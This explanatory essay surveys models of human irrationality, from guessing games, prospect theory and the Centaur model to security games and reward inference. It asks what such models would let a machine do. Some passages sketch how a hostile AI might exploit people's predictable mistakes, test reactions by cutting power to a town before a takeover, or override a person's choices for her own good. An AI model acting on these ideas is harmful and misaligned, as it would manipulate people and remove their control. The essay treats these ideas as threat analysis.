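Level-k reasoning describes people who think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player ignores what the others might do, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. The standard test is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

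When players try to guess two-thirds of the average number chosen, most people reason only a few steps ahead. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Rosemarie Nagel's first experiments with such games in 1995, nobody chose 0, the equilibrium, and only 6% chose a number below 10. A machine that chose 0 against such people would usually lose. For example, if half of a large group picks 33 and half picks 22, the winning number is about 18.

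Expertise helps less than one might expect. When the game has only two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can never lose. Yet only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at conferences on decision-making chose it.

Anger seems to make people's reasoning shallower. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment with a number-picking game in which angry players thought fewer steps ahead than a control group, while sadness had little effect. A machine that knew its opponents were angry could respond by picking a higher number.

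People may also reason differently when they know they are playing a machine. In a similar guessing game, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people chose lower numbers against language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) than against other people. The strongest strategic thinkers were especially likely to choose lower numbers against the models. A machine that had learned only from games among people would therefore have predicted numbers that were too high.

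Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, covers systematic bias in decisions about risk. It has two parts. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, and they treat small probabilities as larger than they are. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical participant valued a gain or loss of x dollars at

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

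so that losing $100 felt more than twice as bad as winning $100 felt good. Their participants treated a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%.

Suppose someone can take $1 or a 1% chance of $100, both worth $1 on average. To this person, the sure dollar has a value of 1 and the gamble has a value of about 0.055 × 57.5 = 3.2, so they gamble. By the same formulas, the person would pay $1 to remove a 1% risk of losing $100, which explains how someone can buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

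When a large loss is likely, people gamble to avoid it. The 1992 estimates imply that someone would rather take an 85% chance of losing $100 than lose $80 for certain, although the gamble costs $5 more on average. A machine that leaves people facing a near-certain loss should therefore expect some of them to fight at poor odds. It could reduce that danger by describing its offer as a gain, if people accepted the description. However, the estimates come from laboratory choices about modest sums and might not apply to people defending their homes.

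### Models learned from data

A machine can learn from records of what people chose instead of starting with a theory. In an early success in 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

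Theory is still useful. Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, started from a psychological model in which people combine an estimate of a gamble's average payoff with a few outcomes they imagine. They gave this model's predictions to a machine-learning program along with other facts about each gamble. The combination won a prediction competition, then did better than dozens of psychological models and better than neural networks with large amounts of data. It also predicted well in experiments unlike those it had learned from.

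Those models predict one kind of decision. The most ambitious general model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

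The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available.

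Centaur also performed well on some experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted choices in a game with three options after training on versions with two, and it did better than Llama on logic problems, although its training included none. In economic games, it correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time, so what it had learned was specific to human behaviour.

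#### The dispute over Centaur

Critics doubt that Centaur relies much on the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still beat specialised models with the task removed and only the participant's past choices left. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed instructions would have predicted only J. Centaur mostly did not follow the order and still predicted people better than the specialised models did, though less well than with the original text.

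A larger test supports Centaur's method. Oh and Gobet trained 14 similar models, then hid different parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. When they left the choices but hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to predict behaviour. Both sides may be partly right, because someone's habits do help to predict their next move, as the rock-paper-scissors programs showed.

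Unfamiliar situations remain a serious weakness for models that predict human choices. In Oh and Gobet's tests, eight closely comparable models gave the actual choice a typical probability of 58–60% in familiar experiments, but only 36–45% in 18 new ones. The new experiments may have been harder to predict for other reasons, but only three of the 14 models did better on them than the study's best ordinary language model, which had no training on psychology experiments.

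Other critics object that Centaur does not explain human behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Wang (2026) argues more generally in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a system can match people's choices without identifying the preferences, habits or limits that produced them.

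A machine that only wanted to exploit people would not need to know why they behave as they do until it planned something that changed their circumstances. For example, people who pay their bills on time out of habit may continue after an AI takes over the bank, but people who do it because they trust the bank may stop, even though both groups' past payments would look identical.

Predicting individuals is also harder than predicting groups. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested an older model, GPT-4, on 70 American survey experiments. It predicted which messages or questions would change people's answers about as well as pooled human forecasts, but overestimated the size of the changes. For individuals, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from telling models a person's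 age, sex, nationality, education and other details. Past behaviour is more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict what they will do in a different one, more accurately than Centaur.

### Whether language models expect people to be too rational

In 2024, leading language models overestimated human rationality. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the options that had the higher average payoff, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

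Newer systems still make this sort of mistake, depending on the situation and how developers trained them. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then give it further training (post-training) to make it a helpful assistant or improve its reasoning. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained version in 22. Telling the models to imagine a selfish or emotional player did not close the gap.

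However, post-trained models did better at predicting one-off games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games, where there was no history between the players. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to expect behaviour that people approve of. That expectation is fairly accurate until a player has been cheated and wants to get even.

This error could matter a great deal for deterrence. An AI assistant that underestimated how strongly people retaliate might provoke them by mistake, as in the power station example, and both sides would suffer.

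The problem has persisted as models have improved. Binz and colleagues tested many models on records of about 208,000 people and found that post-training made the models worse at predicting human responses in every field examined. The newest base models predicted people better than earlier ones, but the loss from post-training had grown. In the Qwen family, the standardised size of this loss rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 answered 87–90% of them correctly, compared with 71% for people, but these two models were less useful than some weaker ones for predicting which questions people would get wrong.

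Models do not always respond as people do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger, more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. The study tested the models' own answers, which are different from their predictions of what people would say. That difference matters if a machine predicts people's choices by working out what it would choose in their place. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered 12 models a standard and a more expensive version of various products. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model choose the expensive version more often, as it does with people. But in only 26% of cases did a change of this kind lead the model to give less weight to price and more to quality, as the theory says it does in humans. Such a model might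 predict a shopper's choice correctly at today's prices but wrongly after a price rise.

A machine could still learn to predict people well. Developers post-train assistants to give correct answers, but a machine could train a separate model to predict human mistakes, and this would take little computing power. Oh and Gobet trained each of their models in 3 to 49 hours on a single graphics processor, and models with around a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) matched the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, also improved predictions in completely new studies by training on 2.9 million answers from earlier ones. A machine's tendency to overestimate human rationality therefore gives people little protection, because studying people could correct it, and it is a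 real danger in a machine that hasn't studied them.

### What a wrong model costs

A machine in a zero-sum game can safely assume that its opponent plays perfectly, because of the minimax theorem. The assumption is much riskier in other games.

Suppose a machine has one guard for two sites, a warehouse and a control room. Raiders would gain 6 from robbing an unguarded site and nothing from trying to rob a guarded one. The machine loses 2 from a successful raid on the warehouse and 10 from one on the control room. The raiders have watched long enough to know how often the guard is at each site.

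Perfect raiders choose whichever site the guard visits less. The machine can therefore steer them to the warehouse by guarding the control room 51% of the time, losing an average of only 1.02 per raid. But the raiders' average gain is 3.06 from the warehouse and 2.94 from the control room, so they lose only 0.12 by choosing the wrong site. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they raid the control room 47% of the time, and the machine's average loss rises to 2.84.

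The table compares this plan with two others. The last column covers raiders with extreme preferences, who want to hurt the machine as much as possible and don't care what they gain.

| What the machine assumes | Time guarding the control room | Loss to perfect raiders | Loss to raiders with β = 1 | Loss to spiteful raiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raiders are perfect | 51% | 1.02 | 2.84 | 4.90 |
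| Raiders have β = 1 | 70% | 1.40 | 1.53 | 3.00 |
| Raiders will do the most damage they can | 83% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Raiders who might be spiteful leave the machine worse off even if they never do anything unusual. If it prepares for the worst and they turn out to be perfect optimisers, it loses 1.67 instead of 1.02. The raiders' average gain rises from 3.06 to 5 because they find the warehouse guarded less often.

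#### Security games

Researchers call problems of this kind security games. Since 2007 Los Angeles International Airport has used software by James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues to randomise its police checkpoints and dog patrols. Early methods assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Pita and colleagues argued in 2010 that human attackers reason imperfectly and may not have watched long enough to know how likely each target is to be guarded, and they designed defences that allowed for both.

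*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Rong Yang, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) compared several defences in an online game. Volunteers chose which of several gates to attack, knowing how likely each was to be guarded. The defence that assumed quantal response did better than the one that assumed perfect attackers. It also did better than a defence based on prospect theory, so adding psychology to a model doesn't always improve it.

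Pita and colleagues' 2012 method, MATCH, uses no detailed model of the attacker. It limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake in proportion to how much the attacker loses. In the raiding example, the 51% plan does badly by this standard. A raider who picks the control room loses only 0.12, but the machine loses an extra 3.88. Under the 70% plan, the raider loses 2.4 from the same mistake and the machine loses 1.6. MATCH beat the quantal response defence in experiments, even when there was a good deal of data on how people attacked.

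A year later, Thanh Nguyen, Yang, Tambe and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise of quantal response but dropped the assumption that attackers calculate average payoffs. In their model, attackers weight the probability that a target is guarded, the reward and the penalty, then add them up. The researchers estimated the weights from past games. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, a defence that used this model did significantly better than MATCH.

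The researchers also tested security intelligence experts, who attacked more rationally than the online volunteers. The new defence still did better than one that assumed perfect attackers, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller. A model of human error helps less against people who make fewer errors, and it can fail if the people it describes behave differently from the ones it faces.

#### Cooking with an ideal partner

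A wrong model of people can do the most harm when a machine is trying to cooperate with them. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. They receive the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

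Some AI cooks trained with copies of themselves, and others with a program that had learned to imitate people from recorded games. The first group developed fast, precise routines and scored very highly together, but they did much worse with human partners because people didn't follow the routines. A cook that expects its partner to step aside at the right moment will block the corridor if the partner hesitates. The second group did better with people overall, although the imitation program was a much weaker player than the copies.

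Carroll and colleagues point out that mistakes have the opposite effect in cooperation from the one they have in a zero-sum game. A machine that plans for a perfect opponent does better than expected when the opponent makes mistakes, but a partner's mistakes can ruin a plan that needed both players to be perfect. A hostile machine faces the same problem if its plot depends on several human helpers, even if they are all willing.

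### Trusting the model, preparing for the worst, or hedging

A machine that has a model of people must still decide how far to rely on it. It can choose the plan that works best if the model is right, or the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever people do. It can also hedge across several models and revise its plan as it learns more.

Trusting the best model makes sense when there is plenty of relevant data, mistakes do little harm and the same situation recurs. Odds chess meets all three conditions, which is why Leela can use search-contempt to plan around a fallible opponent. Online advertising does too. A company that misjudges which headline people will click can change it the same afternoon.

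Preparing for the worst is better when a single error could be disastrous, when little data exists, or when people have a reason to defeat the model. In the raiding example, suppose the machine believes raiders have β = 1 but might be spiteful. The 70% plan has the lower average loss only if the chance of spite is below about 9%. Above that, the machine should guard the control room 83% of the time. Even an unlikely chance of spite can determine the best plan because ignoring it could lead to such large losses.

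Worst-case planning can also be absurdly cautious. A self-driving car that assumed every pedestrian might jump into the road would never pass one. Too much caution usually makes a machine that serves people useless, so its designer has to leave out some possibilities. The plan is then safe only against the behaviour the designer allowed for.

Hedging allows a machine to use a good model without depending on it completely. It gives each model a probability, chooses the plan with the best average result, and revises the probabilities after seeing what people do. Suppose that the machine starts with a 2% chance that the raiders are spiteful and uses the 70% plan. Raiders with β = 1 would attack the control room only 8% of the time, while spiteful ones would always attack it. If the first raid is on the control room, the chance of spite rises to

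0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.083) ≈ 20%

which is well above 9%, so the machine should switch to the 83% plan.

A machine that assumed the raiders would act optimally would learn nothing from this attack, because its model gave the attack a probability of zero. It would need a second model. Giving strange behaviour even a small probability can therefore be valuable.

Hedging also works in cooperation. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained AI cooks in the game Overcooked with varied artificial partners, including earlier, clumsier versions of each partner. The cooks therefore had to learn to work with players of different styles and abilities. These cooks worked better with people than cooks trained with an imitation of human play did.

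People who know that a machine is updating its predictions can try to mislead it. Under the 70% plan, raiders gain 4.2 on average from the warehouse and 1.8 from the control room, so a spiteful attack on the control room gains them 2.4 less. If the attack makes the machine switch to the 83% plan, later raids on the warehouse gain 5 each instead of 4.2. Three of these raids make up the loss, provided the machine doesn't change its plan again. To prevent that, the raiders might have to repeat the control room attack from time to time.

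Updating also requires a second chance. A guard can change his rounds after a robbery, but a machine that tried to seize power and misjudged how people would respond might not get one. It could run small experiments first, such as cutting off the electricity in one town to see how the residents react. Each experiment would risk alerting people, and their reaction to a short power cut might be a poor guide to how they would respond to a takeover.

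## How a machine can infer what imperfect people want

A machine can exploit people just by predicting what they will do, but to serve them it must also decide which of their actions to take as a guide to what they want. Suppose Dana breaks her phone by throwing it at a wall during an argument. A household robot that sees this might conclude that she wanted the phone broken and smash its replacement the next time she is upset, or it might conclude that she made a mistake and arrange a repair. Even if the robot could predict perfectly when Dana throws things, it would still need a way to choose between these responses.

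Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they choose or do. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down and copying the person is not good enough, as with Dana, whose robot copy would throw phones too. The simplest methods assume that people always choose the best option, which would mean that Dana wanted the phone broken. The usual alternative is the Boltzmann-rational model, which allows for random errors. Under this model, one broken phone could be a slip, but if Dana threw her phone in most arguments, the model would imply that she wanted to throw it.

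### One action, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If π stands for everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when

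p(R) = π

The robot can observe only π, and very different pairs of p and R produce the same π:

| What Dana wants | How she chooses | Why she threw the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary things, including a working phone | Well when calm, badly when angry | She made a mistake |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly | She wanted it broken |
| The opposite of what she does at each moment | She always picks the worst option | She wanted to keep it, and failed as she always does |
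| Nothing | She follows fixed rules | One of her rules is to throw things when angry |

The second row is easy to construct by giving a score of 1 to whatever Dana does and 0 to everything else, which makes her behaviour perfect by definition. The third row comes from reversing the signs of the scores and making her choose the lowest instead of the highest.

Watching Dana for longer doesn't help, even if the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. If Dana buys a new phone the next morning, all three explanations still fit. The perfectly rational Dana wanted a broken phone in the evening and a working one at breakfast, the Dana who always fails wanted to go without a phone that morning, and the Dana without goals has a rule about replacing phones.

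The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof about regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best possible result. If the machine can't rule out any goal, every plan has at least half the maximum possible regret under some goal.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. One way to measure simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce all of Dana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three rows of the table come close to this minimum because each adds only a line or two to the description. The sensible explanation in the first row needs much more detail, such as how angry Dana has to be before she stops thinking about the phone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last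 digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

If we reverse all of Dana's goals in the sensible explanation and assume she chooses badly wherever it has her choosing well, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour. It needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost exactly as simple.

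The argument about mirror images is stronger than the argument about length. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are long, and a program's length depends partly on the language it is written in. But the mirror image alone shows that a robot can't use simplicity to determine whether Dana wants a working phone or a broken one.

### What extra assumptions can do

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue one.

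Some of the assumptions can be quite weak. If the robot assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, it can reject the Dana who always fails, and the mirror image too. If it assumes that people want something, it can reject the Dana who only follows rules. To reject the Dana who wanted the phone broken, it needs a stronger assumption, such as that people's wishes about their possessions don't reverse for five minutes during a quarrel. This is usually true, but someone might sincerely think the relief of smashing a phone was worth losing it.

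With assumptions like these, evidence becomes useful. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% chance that Dana wanted the phone broken and an 80% chance that she made a mistake. The next day she pays for a repair. The robot expects a repair 90% of the time after a mistake, but only 10% of the time if she wanted the phone broken. The chance that she wanted it broken falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

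The repair would also be 90% likely under the mirror image. If the robot had not excluded the mirror image at the start, the repair would not have made that explanation any more or less plausible relative to a mistake.

A machine can also assume that people make a particular kind of mistake and infer how strongly it affects each person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for temptation. Its model allows for people who would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. In one example, a person went to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and to a vegetarian café on the other. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model with temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the doughnut shop was hard to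 walk past on some routes.

Efforts to avoid temptation are especially informative. A person who takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop probably doesn't want to eat there. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people similar routes, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and the participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Similarly, if Dana leaves her phone in a drawer before a difficult family dinner, the robot has good evidence that she doesn't want to throw it.

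Knowing how a person made a decision can also help a machine infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and bets against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The bet fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If an observer could see whether she was reasoning from her cards or from Bob's manner, her goal would be clear. Similarly, a robot would have evidence of what Dana wanted if it could tell whether she had thought about the phone at all before she threw it. But it would need to know what her brain activity meant, which is itself a difficult problem.

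A machine should also check whether it has the information the person had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor's decision may look poor in the records because the doctor saw something that nobody wrote down. They look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the decision look optimal. If Dana threw her phone because the battery had started to smoke, she acted sensibly, and a robot that couldn't smell the smoke would wrongly blame her temper.

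*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reward inference treats facts about what people do as instructions about what a machine ought to do. Normative assumptions only partly answer this objection, because someone still has to choose them. The paper adds that goals inferred in one environment may no longer apply once the machine has changed that environment. Even flawless agents are hard to predict in new environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that a competent AI system's past behaviour only partly determines what it would do in a new environment.

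### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A machine that knows how someone goes wrong can sometimes learn more from their mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this by altering the Bellman equation, a standard description of perfect planning:

V(s) = max over actions a of the average of [r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r is the immediate reward for an action, and s′ is the situation that follows. The average is weighted by probability, as in expected utility. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. In words, a situation is worth the reward from the best available action plus the value of wherever that action leads.

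Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation at a time to produce different biases:

| Part of the equation | Change | How it might explain the thrown phone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Dana's judgement slipped at random |
| The probabilities | Exaggerate the chance of good or bad results, or misjudge one's control over them | She assumed the phone would survive |
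| The immediate reward | Compress large gains and losses, and weigh losses differently | Losing the argument loomed too large |
| Adding up rewards | Care only about the best moment | She thought only of the satisfying crash |
| The weight of the future | Discount later rewards too heavily, or look only a few steps ahead | She didn't think about the next day |

The researchers then simulated people with each bias, gave them known goals, and measured how much probability a machine assigned to those goals after observing the people's actions. In the first task, the simulated people moved among ten situations with two possible actions in each. There were 64 possible sets of goals, and the machine observed up to 30 actions. Every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the machine learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The machine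 was given the exact bias in these comparisons.

A second task shows why. People crossed slippery ice towards one of two rewards while trying not to fall into a hole. The perfectly rational person always took the long way round to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A person who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything. So only the short-sighted person's choice revealed whether the smaller reward had any value.

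The third task was a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, so a random guess would give the true set a probability of 25%. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, they merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goals, and the machine typically still gave the true set a probability of 25%. When they planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, and the machine typically gave the true set a probability of 50%.

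Random errors can help for the same reason. Suppose that keeping the phone is worth either 1 or 3 more to Dana than throwing it. A perfectly rational Dana would never throw it, so an observer could not tell which value was right. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she throws it 27% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, or about five times in 20 arguments compared with once. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can learn a person's goals completely from choices with random errors of this kind, but learns nothing from perfect choices.

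#### The cost of the wrong model

The same experiments show that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be dangerous. In some cases the machine did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its original guess. On the ice, for example, when a short-sighted person went for the nearer reward, the machine inferred that this reward was almost as good as the other, but the person had not looked far enough ahead to consider the other one.

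This error can grow quickly. Suppose Dana wants to keep her phone, and the robot starts out 90% sure of that. When she is furious, she throws whatever she is holding. But the robot assumes that she is only noisy, and that she would throw a phone she wanted 5% of the time and one she wanted to destroy 95% of the time. After one throw, it puts the chance that she wants the phone destroyed at about 68%. After a second, it puts the chance at about 98%, whereas if it had learned nothing from her throws, it would still be 90% sure that she wants to keep the phone.

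A roughly correct model often avoids this. In many of the simulations, the machine did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, than when it used the noise model. It also did better than with the noise model when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. In Dana's case, the machine may only need to know that anger makes people careless with objects, not exactly how careless.

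Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows real people's true goals, so they couldn't have checked the machine's inferences about them. Real people also have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. The simulations are good evidence that mistakes can be informative in principle, but they don't show that a machine could learn this much from Dana.

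#### Tests with real people

Researchers who study real people usually test a model by whether it predicts what those people do. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their model assumes that each person has one set of goals but can look further ahead in some situations than in others. It predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Near a vehicle, the pedestrians' estimated foresight shortened and the drivers' lengthened, so a single number for how rational someone is would miss these changes.

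A program that copied people's actions without inferring any goals did even better, at 69% and 79%. It is a working version of the Dana who only follows rules. As with the model Centaur, accurate predictions don't show that a machine has found people's real goals.

### Biased ratings and language models

Developers already use a form of reward inference to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method usually treats raters as Boltzmann-rational, with the same β for every comparison, so any ratings Dana gave just after the argument would count as much as anyone else's.

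Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each rating its own β. A second language model estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias, and the rating then gets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

where t is the probability at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a rating with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, while one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The biased rating still counts slightly in favour of the answer the person chose. If three biased ratings and one sound one disagree about the same pair of answers, the sound one prevails only if its β is more than three times as large.

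The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 biases, with three biased preferences for every correct one. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before any of this training, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted ratings. The improvement over ordinary training depended on how well the model that judged the ratings could detect each bias. It was over 80 percentage points for 21 biases that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for four that it could barely detect.

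These biased ratings were artificial, and the questions had correct answers. In a well-known example of such a bias, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We can't prove in the same way that Dana was wrong to break her own phone, so the method would be much harder to apply to her.

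A shared mood among raters could also cause trouble, because collecting more ratings would not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressed raters may favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If 20% of ratings come from distressed people, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the overall preference for it rises by

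0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points

however many people take part. Training can then enlarge the shift. The developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a weaker penalty lets small differences in score have larger effects. A rise from 50% to 53% raises the answer's score by about 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the model giving the answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

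Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it. Most public evidence of distress among such workers comes from people who review violent or abusive material, and little comes from those who compare chatbot answers. The evidence is better for a different bias, raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with their own views.

### People who are still learning what they want

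Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Suppose Dana tries different ways to calm down after arguments. At first she throws things, goes for walks or calls a friend, but after a few months she always goes for a walk. A robot that averaged her behaviour over the whole period would give too much weight to the early attempts.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study what an observer can infer from such a person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They first assume only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by always recommending whatever the person did last. But it can't learn how much the person values the alternatives. If Dana always goes for a walk, the observer can't tell whether throwing the phone would be almost as good or a disaster.

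The observer can learn more if the person keeps making Boltzmann-style errors even after learning what each option is worth. The difference in value between two options is then

(1/β) × ln(how often they choose one / how often they choose the other)

If β is 1 and Dana settles into walking 60% of the time, calling a friend 30% and throwing something 10%, a walk is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.7 more to her than a call and ln 6 ≈ 1.8 more than throwing something. This calculation works only if the robot knows β and Dana eventually learns the true value of each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not fit this model, since their limits can stop them from ever estimating those values correctly.

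### Obeying, asking and waiting

A machine doesn't have to settle what someone wants before it acts. Suppose that Dana, still furious, orders the robot to smash the phone. Obeying is worth 10 if she really wants this and −100 if she doesn't, because the phone holds the only copies of her photographs. Waiting an hour and asking again is worth 8 if she wants it, since the delay annoys her, and 0 if she doesn't. If w is the probability that she wants it, obeying at once is better only if

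10w − 100(1 − w) > 8w

so the robot should wait unless it is more than 98% sure. If she orders it to switch the phone off instead, a mistake might cost only 1, and the robot should obey whenever w is above a third. A machine can therefore follow most angry orders immediately and save its caution for those that are hard to undo.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Dana might think a violent former partner is tracking her through the phone. If she is right to want it destroyed, an hour's delay might be worth −50. With that value, the robot should obey if w is above about 63%. It might do better to find a safer action that serves the same purpose, such as switching the phone off and taking the battery out.

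Asking a good question can be more useful than waiting. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes robots that ask targeted questions when a few demonstrations leave someone's preferences unclear. The robot could ask Dana whether she wants to be rid of the phone or only wants her brother to stop calling. But her answer is also behaviour the robot has to interpret, and she might give it in anger too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

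A calm answer is not always better either, since people can make mistakes calmly, as in the cab problem. Dana may also have good reasons to be angry with her brother that she plays down when she is calm, because keeping the peace is easier. If the robot always preferred her calm wishes to her angry ones, it would need another normative assumption to justify that.

### Overriding people for their own good

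A machine that tries to satisfy people's inferred goals as fully as possible has a reason to take decisions away from them. If Dana's own choices achieve 90% of what she could get, and the robot's would achieve all of it, the robot serves her goals better by taking over. In an earlier paper, Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this reason for taking over the "darker side" of that argument.

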